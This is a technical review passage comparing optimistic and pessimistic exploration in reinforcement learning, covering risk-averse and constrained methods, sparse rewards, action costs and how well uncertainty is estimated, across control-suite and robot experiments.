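Collecting data and drawing conclusions can also be treated separately when an agent aims to avoid very low returns. Such an agent might maximise its average return in the worst quarter of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) show that optimism can help the agent learn this cautious policy sooner.

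Their agent learns a return distribution for each action. If it has tried an action n times, it moves c/√n of the total probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible return. Suppose an action returned 0 in a fifth of its tries and 10, the best possible return, in the rest. The worst quarter of outcomes then averages 2. With c = 1, the optimistic estimate of that average is 10 after 25 tries, 4 after 400 and 2.4 after 10,000. The agent becomes less optimistic about an action as it tries it more, but it still guards against bad luck by judging the action on its worst outcomes.

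Keramati and colleagues prove that, if c is large enough, these estimates are optimistic for a fixed policy in an environment with a small table of states. They do not prove this for an agent that is still improving its policy. In simulations of machine replacement, HIV treatment and diabetes treatment, their agent learned cautious policies faster than agents that explored with random actions.

For the diabetes simulator, Keramati and colleagues tuned the algorithm on one simulated patient and tested it on three others. Compared with random exploration, it reduced the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar from 11.2% to 4.2% for one patient, 2.3% to 1.4% for another and 3.3% to 1.7% for the third. They attribute this to faster learning, since the algorithm has no mechanism for avoiding danger during exploration. This comparison doesn't show that optimism is safer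 than pessimism while the agent learns.

An agent may also have to keep a separate safety cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, adapt Optimistic Actor-Critic to this problem. Their algorithm, ORAC, explores towards actions with a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of worst-case cost. Each cost critic predicts how costs vary by chance, and ORAC uses the high end of that range as the worst case. Where the critics' worst-case estimates differ, ORAC uses an optimistic, lower value. It also gives cost less weight when this estimate is below the limit.

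One test of ORAC used a small maze with a cost limit of 5. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but 20 in the worst 5% of episodes. A cautious agent should therefore take the long path.

| Chance of a guard | Cautious agent without optimism | ORAC |
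|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| 10% | 3 of 10 runs | 8 of 10 runs |

The table counts the runs in which each agent learned to take the long path. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent without optimism overestimated the cost of the long path and so never explored it properly, which is pessimistic underexploration applied to costs. Because agents in early tests had not explored the long path enough, they also placed a small bonus reward in a corner of the maze, so optimism was not the only thing encouraging exploration. ORAC's advantage was much smaller in two standard navigation tasks.

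ORAC aims for a policy that is safe after training but doesn't guarantee safety during training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses this with COX-Q, which limits the exploratory shift. If the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10 and each unit of shift adds 1, the agent shifts by at most 2 units. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, the agent looks for a direction that should neither reduce reward nor raise cost.

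In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues counted collisions and departures from the road while each agent was collecting data.

| Scenario | SAC with a cost penalty | ORAC-style exploration | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,570 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 1,755 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 1,965 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

Unrestricted optimism roughly doubled the number of unsafe events compared with SAC, and COX-Q removed nearly all of that increase. In 2,000 test episodes per scenario, COX-Q had 99, 12 and 21 collisions in the three scenarios, while SAC had 194, 33 and 55. Some of that improvement probably comes from COX-Q's different critics. Li and colleagues also trained each agent only once on these tasks.

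The restriction made little difference in navigation tasks with sparse costs, where COX-Q performed about the same with its own exploration rule, ORAC's rule or no optimistic exploration. The direction that raised reward conflicted with the direction that lowered cost in fewer than 10% of early steps, so the two rules seldom differed. The critics also underestimated costs early in training, and the agents exceeded the cost limit. An agent that has rarely hit anything can't reliably predict which actions will take it over that limit. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in such tasks is the biased cost estimate, not the exploration rule.

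## Does optimism help more when rewards are sparse?

The five-model example suggests that optimism should help more when rewards are sparse, because the choice of summary mattered far more for the sparse reward than for the dense one. Luis and colleagues tested this on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots. They trained EQR-SAC's actor on a single quantile of the value distribution, at level 0.5, 0.69 or 0.88.

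The quantile level had little or no effect on the two tasks with dense rewards, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. It had a large effect on the two tasks with sparse rewards, but in opposite directions. In reacher-hard, where a two-jointed arm has to put its tip on a small target, the median did best and the 0.88 quantile did worst. In finger-spin, where a robotic finger has to keep an object spinning fast, the 0.88 quantile did best and the median did worst.

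Luis and colleagues tested no level below 0.5, so their experiment compares a neutral objective with two degrees of optimism and does not show how a pessimistic agent would have done on any of the four tasks. *UACER* (2025) compares optimism with pessimism inside one algorithm, but in a setting where an adversary disturbs the agent during training. It tests an optimistic estimate from an ensemble of critics against three pessimistic ones: the minimum of the critics, and the mean minus an uncertainty term whose weight either grows or shrinks over time. The optimistic estimate performed best. However, coping with an adversary is a different problem from finding a rare reward, so this result is only weak evidence about reacher-hard or finger-spin.

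### The sixteen-task benchmark

The main benchmark of Luis and colleagues covers 16 tasks from the same suite and compares the mean objective with the mean plus one standard deviation. Each agent trained for 250 episodes of 1,000 steps, with ten seeds per task. A step earns at most 1, so the highest possible score is 1,000. Eight of the tasks have an all-or-nothing reward, and the table gives EQR-SAC's average scores on them, with standard errors.

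| Sparse task | Mean | Mean plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-cup | 977 ± 1 | 929 ± 19 |
| Cartpole balance | 998 ± 2 | 968 ± 15 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 566 ± 54 | 511 ± 87 |
| Finger-spin | 567 ± 147 | 462 ± 154 |
| Finger-turn-easy | 221 ± 20 | 461 ± 58 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 834 ± 16 | 834 ± 16 |
| Reacher-easy | 931 ± 22 | 978 ± 3 |
| Reacher-hard | 920 ± 16 | 965 ± 10 |

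Optimism raises the average score on the eight sparse tasks by 11 points, with a standard error of about 31. Without finger-turn-easy, it lowers the average by 21 points. The difference is about two standard errors or more on five of the eight tasks, and three of those five favour optimism. Among the eight dense tasks, only walker-run shows a difference that large relative to its standard error (779 with optimism, 727 without), and the average gain is less than one point. In both the benchmark and the quantile experiment, the choice of objective matters more when rewards are sparse, but sparsity doesn't determine which objective wins.

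The two experiments give opposite results, though, on the two sparse tasks they share. In the benchmark, optimism helps on reacher-hard but does worse on finger-spin.

Chance alone could explain the difference on finger-spin. The large standard errors suggest that each run either learned the task or failed almost completely. If a successful run scores about 950 and a failed one about 0, the two averages correspond to roughly six and five successes out of ten, so the objectives may differ by only one successful run. If every run had a 50% chance of learning the task under either objective, the success counts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Chance could also explain the finger-spin ranking in the quantile experiment.

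Chance is a less convincing explanation for reacher-hard, where the benchmark difference is about 2.5 standard errors. But one experiment compares a high quantile with the median, while the other compares the mean plus a standard deviation with the mean. These objectives can rank the same actions differently when distributions are skewed, as they tend to be with sparse rewards. So neither experiment alone shows whether optimism generally helps or hurts on reacher-hard.

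Luis and colleagues also combine all 16 tasks into one score, the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the optimistic objective scored 0.76 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.81) and the mean objective 0.73 (0.65 to 0.81). After 100 episodes, the optimistic objective scored 0.61 and the mean objective 0.63. The intervals overlap too much for either difference to mean much. The interquartile mean is also poorly suited to this question because it discards many of the complete failures that optimism is supposed to prevent.

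### Two competitors: QR-MBPO and SAC

In the benchmark, optimism had its largest effects on a competing algorithm, QR-MBPO. It also learns quantiles from simulated experience, but its critic doesn't average over possible next states, so the spread of its quantiles combines uncertainty from limited knowledge with randomness in outcomes. Adding one standard deviation to the mean raised its score on finger-spin from 1 to 734. The same change cut its score on sparse cartpole swing-up, in which a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright, from 476 to 132. Both differences are more than three standard errors.

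Optimism also hurt QR-MBPO on several dense tasks. Its score fell from 639 to 533 on quadruped-run and from 679 to 598 on cheetah-run. The finding that optimism hardly matters under dense rewards therefore holds for EQR-SAC but not for QR-MBPO.

SAC had the highest score of all seven agents on three of the sparse tasks: finger-spin (828), cartpole swing-up (694) and finger-turn-easy (571). SAC is pessimistic in that it trains on the smaller of two critics' estimates, but this seems to matter far less here than the source of its training data. It is the only agent in the benchmark that learns from real experience without a model. MBPO, which shares SAC's codebase but trains its agent entirely on simulated runs, scored 0.1 on both finger-spin and cartpole swing-up.

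One possible reason is that the model has to predict the reward as well as the next state. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model trained almost entirely on zeros tends to predict zero everywhere. An agent that practises only inside such a model could collect a real reward and still learn nothing from it. A fair test of pessimism would require training EQR-SAC itself on a quantile below 0.5.

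### Making one task sparser

Comparing a sparse task with a dense one changes the robot, the goal and the dynamics along with the reward, so Sukhija and colleagues instead made the reward of a single task sparser in steps. A radio-controlled car has to park by drifting into position. The reward is highest at the target and falls with distance, and it falls faster when a setting called the margin is smaller. If the reward follows a bell-shaped curve that drops to a tenth of its peak at the margin, a car 10 units from the target earns 0.56 of the full reward with a margin of 20, but only 0.0001 with a margin of 5.

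Both agents learned a Bayesian model of the car, starting from a rough physical simulation. The greedy agent planned for reward alone, while the optimistic agent added SOMBRL's bonus for model uncertainty. In simulation, the two performed about equally with the original margin of 20. As the margin shrank, the greedy agent fell behind, and with the sparsest reward it failed completely.

Sukhija and colleagues then used a margin of 5 on a real car. The greedy agent learned the manoeuvre in only one of five attempts, and in the other four it learned to stay at the starting position. The optimistic agent learned to park within 20 episodes.

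This is the most direct evidence that sparsity itself makes optimism more valuable, because the car and the algorithm stayed the same while the reward changed. However, the experiment covers only one task, with five seeds, and compares optimism only with greedy planning. The weight on the optimism bonus also fell steadily from 0.5 to zero by the tenth episode, after which the agent planned greedily. The experiment therefore supports exploring optimistically at the start of training, whereas EQR-SAC trains its actor on the optimistic objective throughout.

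The same kind of bonus could slow learning with a different schedule. When Sukhija and colleagues added it to Dreamer, the agent learned more slowly than ordinary Dreamer on two sparse-reward tasks, reacher-hard and finger-turn-hard. They started the bonus's weight at the same value in every environment and let an automatic rule adjust it. They suspect that a smaller weight would have been enough on those two tasks.

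### How much optimism?

Two studies from 2026 vary the degree of optimism within one algorithm. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, make the learned model itself optimistic instead of adding a bonus to its predictions. In its basic form, their method chooses the model p that maximises

α J(p, π) + (1/t) Σ log p(s′|s, a)

Here J(p, π) is the return that the current policy π would earn if p were correct, and the sum runs over the t recorded steps. The first term favours models in which the agent does well, the second favours models that fit the data, and α sets their relative weight. The method needs no ensemble or estimate of uncertainty, because the second term keeps the first from distorting the model wherever the agent has plenty of data.

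This is sensitive to α. For example, suppose an action might earn a reward of 1 but has failed in all n of its trials. If the policy takes that action, the best model under this objective gives it a success probability of 1 − n/(αt), or zero once n exceeds αt. After 500,000 steps with α = 0.0001, αt is 50, so an action that has failed ten times still gets a probability of 0.8, and one that has failed fifty times gets zero. With α = 0.1, αt is 50,000, so the probability would stay above zero until the action had failed 50,000 times.

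The full algorithm scales its terms differently, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the experiments show a similar pattern. On sparse cartpole swing-up, α = 0.1 gave poor results, while smaller values outperformed ordinary Dreamer. Mete and colleagues used 0.0001 for every task in their main comparison.

That comparison complements the car experiment because it includes three tasks that each have a dense-reward and a sparse-reward version with the same physics. The agent received either measurements of the robot's state or camera images. Each cell gives the average score over ten seeds, first for ordinary Dreamer and then for the optimistic version.

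| Task and input | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up, measurements | 150 → 237 | 8 → 35 |
| Acrobot swing-up, images | 259 → 219 | 14 → 39 |
| Cartpole swing-up, measurements | 839 → 855 | 664 → 747 |
| Cartpole swing-up, images | 867 → 867 | 752 → 796 |
| Cartpole balance, measurements | 990 → 993 | 964 → 1,000 |

Optimism raised the sparse score in all five pairs, by between 24 and 83 points, and in four of them it helped the sparse version more than the dense one. The exception was the acrobot (a two-link arm that has to swing itself upright) with measurements, where the dense version gained 86 points and the sparse one 26. Some of the improvement came from fewer bad runs rather than better typical ones. On cartpole swing-up with measurements, the median rose only from 762 to 784, and on sparse cartpole balance it was already 1,000 without optimism. The acrobot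 remained almost unsolved with a sparse reward.

On Atari, optimism helped most in games that give points often. Mete and colleagues report that it raised the average score over 26 games from 97% to 153% of human level, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human is 100%. Two such games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 points of that gain. On Private Eye, where rewards are sparse, the average score rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median run scored 100 with or without optimism. On Freeway, where rewards are also sparse, the agent scored zero in both cases.

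Li and colleagues' SLOPE method addresses robot manipulation tasks that give a reward only on success. In most of the experiments, the agent starts with a few demonstrations, so it has already seen the reward. When training the critic, SLOPE multiplies the loss by τ if the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ if it is too high. This τ is a weight, not a quantile level, and the two affect value estimates very differently. For an action that succeeds 20% of the time, τ = 0.55 raises the estimated value from 0.2 to about 0.23. If one model in five predicts a reward of 1, EQR-SAC's 0.88 quantile raises the estimate to 1. SLOPE's optimism also concerns returns rather than uncertainty about the model, so it would persist however much data the agent collected.

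Li and colleagues compared slight optimism (τ = 0.55) with the neutral τ = 0.5 on three sparse tasks, and it improved learning on all of them. Optimism raised the final success rate most when a robot arm had to pick an object out of a hole. When the arm had to place an object beyond a wall, optimism mainly sped up learning, and the neutral version partly caught up. Values well above 0.55 made performance worse. Li and colleagues switched this optimism off for their dense-reward experiments, reasoning that exploration is easier there, so their results can't show whether sparse tasks benefit more.

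Li and colleagues also tried an exploration bonus for disagreement between critics, which is closer to EQR-SAC's mean plus one standard deviation. They added the standard deviation of five critics' estimates to the reward, in an agent with the same demonstrations as SLOPE but none of its other changes. The bonus gave a modest and unstable improvement on a sparse-reward task of picking up and placing an object, but it did worse than no bonus on inserting a peg into a hole, where the reward is also sparse. They suggest that insertion allows only a narrow range of successful movements, and that the bonus pulls the arm away from the movements in the demonstrations.

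### What does sparsity measure?

Several of these experiments include both reacher-hard and finger-spin. The table shows how the optimistic agent did relative to its less optimistic counterpart.

| Comparison | Reacher-hard | Finger-spin |
|---|---|---|
| EQR-SAC, 0.88 quantile against median | Worse | Better |
| EQR-SAC, mean plus one standard deviation against mean | 965 against 920 | 462 against 567 |
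| QR-MBPO, same two objectives | 905 against 922 | 734 against 1 |
| Dreamer with SOMBRL's bonus, from images | Slower to learn | Better |
| Optimistic Dreamer, from measurements | 959 against 960 | 624 against 610 |
| Optimistic Dreamer, from images | 933 against 961 | 629 against 710 |

Neither column favours optimism throughout, so a sparse reward is not enough to make optimism useful. Part of the trouble is that "sparse" can mean either that few situations earn a reward or that the agent's current policy rarely reaches those situations.

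The two sparse cartpole tasks separate these meanings. They use the same cart and pole and give the same reward for keeping the pole upright. In the balance task the pole starts nearly upright, so the agent earns rewards from the beginning, while in the swing-up task the pole starts hanging down. In the benchmark of Luis and colleagues, the seven agents scored between 895 and 998 on the balance task and between 0.1 and 694 on the swing-up task. The agent doesn't have to search for reward in the balance task, and optimism lowered the scores of both EQR-SAC (from 998 to 968) and QR-MBPO (from 977 to 895) there.

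The chance that the starting policy reaches the reward within the training budget is therefore the better guide to whether an agent needs deliberate exploration. If an agent's starting policy reaches the reward in one episode out of 100, it has a 92% chance of finding it within the benchmark's 250 episodes. If it reaches the reward only once in 10,000 episodes, the chance is about 2.5%. Optimism could save the first agent some time, but the second may learn nothing without it.

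How much optimism helps also depends on the algorithm. On finger-spin, SAC scored 828 without optimism, so random variation in its actions was enough to find the reward and learn from it. Three of the model-based agents trained without optimism (MBPO, QU-SAC and QR-MBPO with the mean objective) scored 3 or less on the same task with the same number of steps. Optimism could therefore greatly improve QR-MBPO's score even though SAC could solve the task without it.

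Rewards also become less rare as the agent learns. An agent that scores 965 on reacher-hard earns a reward on about 96% of its steps, though the task still counts as sparse. By then it has little left to discover, and an actor that still trains on high estimates may lose some reward without any benefit in return. The car agent of Sukhija and colleagues had dropped its bonus by the tenth episode, which may be one reason optimism worked consistently there.

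Optimism doesn't always help, even when the agent rarely reaches the reward at first. On sparse cartpole swing-up, the starting policy almost never brings the pole upright, yet optimism cut QR-MBPO's score by more than two-thirds. An optimistic agent favors actions whose value estimates are high and uncertain, and these lead to the reward only if the uncertainty reflects what the agent has yet to learn about reaching it.

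## Do action costs make optimism necessary?

Until an agent first reaches a sparse reward, its only feedback is the action cost, so it can improve its score only by moving less. Moving less also makes it less likely to find the reward.

### Why doing nothing becomes a local optimum

A local optimum is a policy that scores higher than every slightly different policy but may score lower than a very different one. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, illustrate this with a hanging pendulum that earns a reward only when it is nearly upright and nearly still. An agent that never pushes scores 0, and one that pushes a little scores less, because pushes are penalized and the pendulum stays near the bottom. Only a long, coordinated series of pushes scores more than 0, and no small change to the policy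 of never pushing produces one.

An episode lasts 400 steps. The agent earns at most 1 per step, and in the hardest version each push has an action cost of up to 0.2. Pushing at full force throughout would subtract 80 from the return, while keeping the pendulum upright for half the episode would add about 200, so swinging it up is well worthwhile. But an agent that pushes at random without ever reaching the top loses about 70 per episode, which it can avoid by not pushing. Training therefore tends to remove the random movements that might have led to the reward.

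Whether resting is a local optimum also depends on the reward for a small push. Suppose a push of size a earns extra reward ba, as in a dense-reward task that rewards any movement towards the target. With a squared cost, the net gain is ba − ρa², which is highest at a = b/(2ρ). Raising ρ makes the best push smaller but never reduces it to zero. If the cost is proportional to the size of the push, the net gain is (b − K)a, and resting is best whenever K exceeds b. In a sparse-reward task, b is zero near the resting position, so resting is a local optimum with either cost.

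The five-model example shows how optimism can lead the agent to act. Four models predict no reward for an untried action, and the fifth predicts a reward of 1. Suppose trying the action has a known cost c, and the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth exactly 0. Subtracting c from all five predictions doesn't change their spread.

| Objective | Score for trying | The agent tries the action if |
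|---|---|---|
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.2 − c | never |
| Median | −c | never |
| Mean | 0.2 − c | c is below 0.2 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.6 − c | c is below 0.6 |
| 0.9 quantile | 1 − c | c is below 1 |

At c = 0.5, an agent that follows the mean objective never acts, even though trying once would be worthwhile. If a single try shows which model is right, the agent loses 0.3 on average in the first episode. There is a one-in-five chance that it can then earn 0.5 in every later episode, so on average it breaks even after four episodes in total.

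The two kinds of optimism respond differently to a rising cost. If a share p of the models predicts a reward of 1, an agent with coefficient λ tries the action when

λ > (c − p) / √(p(1 − p))

With c = 0.5, λ has to exceed 0.75 if one model in five predicts the reward, and 4.9 if one in a hundred does. A higher cost requires a higher λ. With a quantile, the result depends only on whether enough models predict the reward, as long as c is below 1.

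If no model predicts a reward, all five predictions are −c and every objective in the table keeps the agent at rest.

### H-UCRL and rising penalties

Curi and colleagues developed H-UCRL, the optimistic method that lets the planner choose where each next state falls within the model's range of uncertainty. Leaving out random noise, the planned next state is

s′ = μ(s, a) + β Σ(s, a) η(s)

where μ is the model's mean prediction, Σ is its uncertainty about that prediction, and β sets the width of the range. The planner chooses the real action a and also η, a set of imagined controls between −1 and 1. Real actions have a cost, but imagined controls are free. If the range extended 5° either side of the predicted angle at every step, 36 steps of favourable choices could lift the pendulum through 180° without a single push.

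The agent then carries out only the real actions. The pendulum falls short of the plan, the new data narrow the range along that path, and later plans have to rely more on real pushes. Curi and colleagues plotted planned and actual movements over the first six episodes. The first plan already reached the upright position, and the actual movements came to match the plans as the model improved, though this took longer with higher penalties.

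The experiment compared H-UCRL with two other agents. A greedy agent drew each next state at random from the model's predictions, so that good and bad luck averaged out. The other agent used an approximate form of posterior sampling, planning each episode with one of the ensemble's five networks. Without an action penalty, all three solved the pendulum task. At a penalty of 0.1, the greedy agent found the swing-up only in some runs, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL found it. Only the penalty changed between these tests, so they are direct evidence that a cost can make optimism necessary in a task that otherwise doesn't need it. H-UCRL's advantage held for two kinds of neural-network ensemble and for Gaussian process models.

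Cart-pole gave a similar result. The reward depends on how close the tip of the pole is to its target, and a push of size a, which can be at most 3, costs ρa². At ρ = 0.2, a full push costs 1.8, more than the maximum reward for a single step. H-UCRL found a way to swing the pole up after about five episodes. Posterior sampling did so in only one run, after the 35th episode, and the greedy agent never did.

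Action penalties had no such effect on two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target or pushes an object to one. The reward in these tasks falls with the squared distance to the target, so even a small movement can increase it, and all three agents did equally well at every penalty. Curi and colleagues then changed the reaching task so that the arm earned a noticeable reward only near the target. H-UCRL did better than the other two agents on this version, particularly at higher penalties. Both results fit the argument about small pushes.

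The results on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, fit this pattern less well. Its reward is dense, yet H-UCRL learned faster than the other two agents even without an action penalty. At a penalty of 1, its lead was considerable, and the other two got stuck in poor local optima. Running requires several joints to work together, so small movements of single joints may earn very little despite the dense reward.

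The failure of posterior sampling is surprising, because it is also meant to explore deliberately. Larger ensembles hardly helped on the pendulum. With 20, 50 or 100 networks, posterior sampling succeeded in one run out of five at a penalty of 0.1 and in none at 0.2. Curi and colleagues then saved the five networks that H-UCRL had trained after its first, fifth and tenth episodes, and searched for the best policy under each network separately. After the first episode, no single network predicted a swing-up worth the action penalty, although H-UCRL could plan one using the same five networks together. At a penalty of 0.1, a single network predicted one only after ten episodes, and at 0.2 none did even then.

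H-UCRL succeeds here because it can use favourable predictions from different networks at different steps. If an agent relies on one network at a time, all five may predict −c, even when switching between them at each step would give a predicted route to the reward. However, H-UCRL's plan may combine predictions that could not all be true in any single environment. Its regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode, so it guarantees little for a 400-step task.

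### Mountain Car and the scale of rewards

On Mountain Car, which has a sparse reward and a penalty for each push, Luis and colleagues found that EQR-SAC and QR-MBPO performed best overall when trained on the mean plus one standard deviation. Both outperformed SAC, MBPO and the version of QU-SAC that trains on the average of its critics. Both did much worse when trained on the mean alone.

In one training run, EQR-SAC already had a nearly optimal policy after 5,000 steps, but its value estimates were too low. It then tried other policies and had returned to the good one by 12,000 steps, with much more accurate estimates. In one corner of the state space, though, the uncertainty stayed high throughout training. Luis and colleagues suspect that each model smooths out the sudden jump in reward at the goal differently, so their predictions never converge there.

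They ran the task with the original rewards and with all rewards multiplied by 0.5 or 0.1. The multiplier shrinks both the reward at the goal and the penalty for pushing, so the action cost relative to the goal reward is the same in all three versions.

Rescaling cannot even change which action the optimistic objective prefers. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies the value in every candidate environment by k, and therefore also the mean and the standard deviation:

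k × mean + λ × k × standard deviation = k × (mean + λ × standard deviation)

The ranking of actions stays the same, as it does when actions are ranked by the mean alone or by any quantile. If the scale of the rewards affects learning, the effect must come from parts of the algorithm that don't shrink with the rewards, such as SAC's bonus for randomness.

For example, suppose a precise policy scores 8 and a more random one scores 5, and the bonus adds 1 to the random policy. The precise policy leads 8 to 6. Dividing all rewards by ten leaves the bonus at 1, so the random policy now leads 1.5 to 0.8. SAC adjusts the size of the bonus during training to keep randomness near a fixed target, so the effect should be largest early on, before the bonus has adapted. EQR-SAC's loss could also have an effect, because it treats errors above 1 differently from errors below 1, whatever the scale of the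 rewards. These effects are inferred from the formulas, and Luis and colleagues do not report testing them.

The three versions of Mountain Car therefore test whether the result holds when the scale changes, but all three include the action cost. They show that optimism helps when a sparse reward is combined with an action cost, but not how much of the benefit is due to the cost.

### QU-SAC and Dreamer with added costs

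In the QU-SAC paper, Luis and colleagues added an action cost to six sparse-reward tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, equal to ρ times the squared length of the action, with ρ between 0.01 and 0.2 depending on the task. They compared four agents over 500 episodes with five seeds each. Two were optimistic with λ = 1, one using the variance network and the other using only the disagreement between the critics. The third trained on the mean of the critics, and the fourth was MBPO.

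QU-SAC with the variance network did best on four of the six tasks and had the best overall score. Its clearest success was pendulum swing-up, where MBPO and the agent trained on the mean did not explore enough to find the reward. The agent that used only the critics' disagreement did better, but not in every run. Luis and colleagues attribute the network's success to the uncertainty it passes back from later steps.

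Sukhija and colleagues took up the same question for agents that learn from images. They added a cost of K‖a‖ to CartPole and Finger-spin, where ‖a‖ is the length of the action vector. They report that ordinary Dreamer failed on both tasks, while Dreamer with SOMBRL's bonus earned much higher returns. On Finger-spin, the optimistic version already did better without a cost, so the cost can't account for the whole gap there.

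The cost formula that Sukhija and colleagues used discourages exploration through small random movements more than a squared cost does, unless K is much smaller than ρ. With the same multiplier, the cost of an action of length 0.1 is ten times as large under their formula, because the squared length is only 0.01. The two formulas give the same cost at length 1.

### EQR-SAC with added costs

Luis and colleagues got a different result when they tested EQR-SAC on two sparse-reward tasks with added action costs, cartpole swing-up and pendulum swing-up. The cost was again the squared length of the action, times a multiplier that started at 0.001 for the cartpole and 0.01 for the pendulum and went up to three times those values. They trained the actor on the 0.5, 0.69 or 0.88 quantile.

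Luis and colleagues found that more optimism did not improve the final score on either task and mostly slowed learning. The action costs hurt SAC, a standard algorithm, much as they did in Mountain Car, but EQR-SAC could handle them without optimism.

In the five-model example, however, neither the median nor the 0.69 quantile is ever high enough to offset the cost of an untried action. If the example were a good guide to this experiment, only the agent using the 0.88 quantile would have learned the tasks.

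The agents may not have needed optimism to find the reward. Actions in these tasks range from −1 to 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so full force throughout would lower the score by at most 3 on the cartpole and 30 on the pendulum, out of a possible 1,000. Random movement is therefore penalized very little. Once the agent has reached the reward by accident, most of the models should begin to predict it, which raises the median too.

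EQR-SAC's median is also less cautious than a true median, because the smoothed loss turns it into a mean when errors are smaller than 1. If the critic trained directly on the five predictions in the example, its output at level 0.5 would be 0.2 instead of 0. Its outputs at levels 0.69 and 0.88 would be 0.36 and 0.65. All three agents would then try an action with a cost below 0.2. This applies only while the predicted values are small, which is likely early in a sparse-reward task.

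Neither explanation accounts for the slower learning. It may occur because an optimistic agent keeps testing uncertain actions after it has found the reward, and each test incurs an action cost.

### Two results on the pendulum

The two papers by Luis and colleagues report conflicting results on pendulum swing-up, though their experiments differ in several ways. With QU-SAC, the neutral agent failed to find the reward, and optimism solved the problem. With EQR-SAC, the neutral agent did at least as well as the optimistic ones.

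| | QU-SAC | EQR-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Five critics and a variance network | One critic with 21 quantiles |
| Neutral objective | Mean of the five critics | Median |
| Optimistic objective | Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.69 or 0.88 quantile |
| Cost per step | 0.05 × squared action | Up to 0.03 × squared action |
| Highest possible cost per episode | 50 | 30 |

The disagreement might come from the size of the action cost, since the formula is the same. Suppose one model in five predicts that 50 steps at full force will bring the pendulum upright for 10 steps, with a reward of 1 for each, while the other four predict no reward. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 5.8 at the start, so its mean over the five models is 1.16. At QU-SAC's multiplier of 0.05, the action cost is 1.98, and an agent trained on the mean would stay at rest. At EQR-SAC's base multiplier of 0.01,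 the action cost is 0.40, and the same agent would try the swing-up. At 0.03, it is 1.19, about equal to the mean reward. An agent trained on the mean plus one standard deviation, which is 3.47 before the action cost, would try the swing-up at all three multipliers.

A result without added action costs also suggests that the size of the cost matters. In the main EQR-SAC benchmark, an agent trained on the mean of five critics scored 809 on pendulum swing-up, close to EQR-SAC's 834. Such an agent can therefore find the reward when there is no added cost for movement, and the type of critic makes little difference on this task. The benchmark isn't exactly comparable with the QU-SAC experiment, because the benchmark agents trained on simulated data from the last ten model updates rather than only the latest one.

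The results of Curi and colleagues are consistent with this, although their pendulum has a different cost formula. At their lower penalty, the cost of full force is 10% of the highest possible reward per step, and the greedy agent failed in some runs. At the higher penalty, the cost is 20%, and the greedy agent always failed. The cost is 5% in the QU-SAC experiment and at most 3% in the EQR-SAC experiment. Except for SAC, the agents without optimism had trouble on the pendulum only at the higher costs.

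The strength of the optimism also differs, because λ = 1 has a much larger effect with QU-SAC's variance network than without it. On the pendulum, λ = 1 without the variance network worked in only some runs. The inequality for λ would predict this if an action cost of 0.05 is near the limit of what the weaker optimism can overcome. At a lower action cost, the extra optimism from the variance network could be unnecessary and only delay learning.

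Training EQR-SAC with a cost of 0.05 would show whether the size of the cost explains the disagreement. If the median still did as well as the higher quantiles, the cause would have to be the critics or the way they measure uncertainty. The cartpole needs the same test, because QU-SAC was trained there with a multiplier of 0.01 and EQR-SAC with at most 0.003.

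## Does the result depend on how well uncertainty is estimated?

An optimistic agent relies on the upper end of its value distribution, so it can fail when that end is wrong, even on a task where an accurate upper estimate would work. This could explain why the benefit of optimism varies between environments, since an algorithm may estimate uncertainty well in some and badly in others. A rival explanation is that optimism wastes effort wherever random actions already find the reward, however accurate the estimates are.

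### Errors in EQR-SAC's upper estimates

Luis and colleagues compared EQR's estimates of 100 quantiles of the best policy's value with the true quantiles in a gridworld of three connected 5×5 rooms. The errors were typically close to zero near the median and largest at both ends of the distribution. An actor that trains on the 0.88 quantile therefore uses a less reliable part of the estimate than one that trains on the median.

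Errors in the highest and lowest quantiles have less effect on the mean plus one standard deviation, because it combines all the quantiles. If the value distribution is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of 51 quantiles is too high by 1, this objective rises by about 0.07. That may be one reason optimism hurt EQR-SAC on reacher-hard when the actor used the 0.88 quantile but not when it used the mean plus one standard deviation.

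The quantile errors also grow as the theory's assumptions fail. In the test that showed this, the errors stayed near zero while the assumptions held, whether the value distribution was bell-shaped, two-peaked or heavy-tailed. They remained fairly small even at the strongest correlation tested between transitions and values. Robot tasks break the assumptions too, but Luis and colleagues did not measure quantile errors on them.

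Small errors in a reward estimate also build up from step to step, as overestimates do. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, warn that such errors can cause unnecessary exploration when an agent simply adds a bonus to an unreliable reward estimate. Their agent instead plans with the reward

(1 − P) r + P E

where r is the estimated reward, E is the epistemic uncertainty and P is E divided by its largest possible value. At P = 1 the agent ignores its reward estimate entirely, and as data accumulate it relies on the estimate more.

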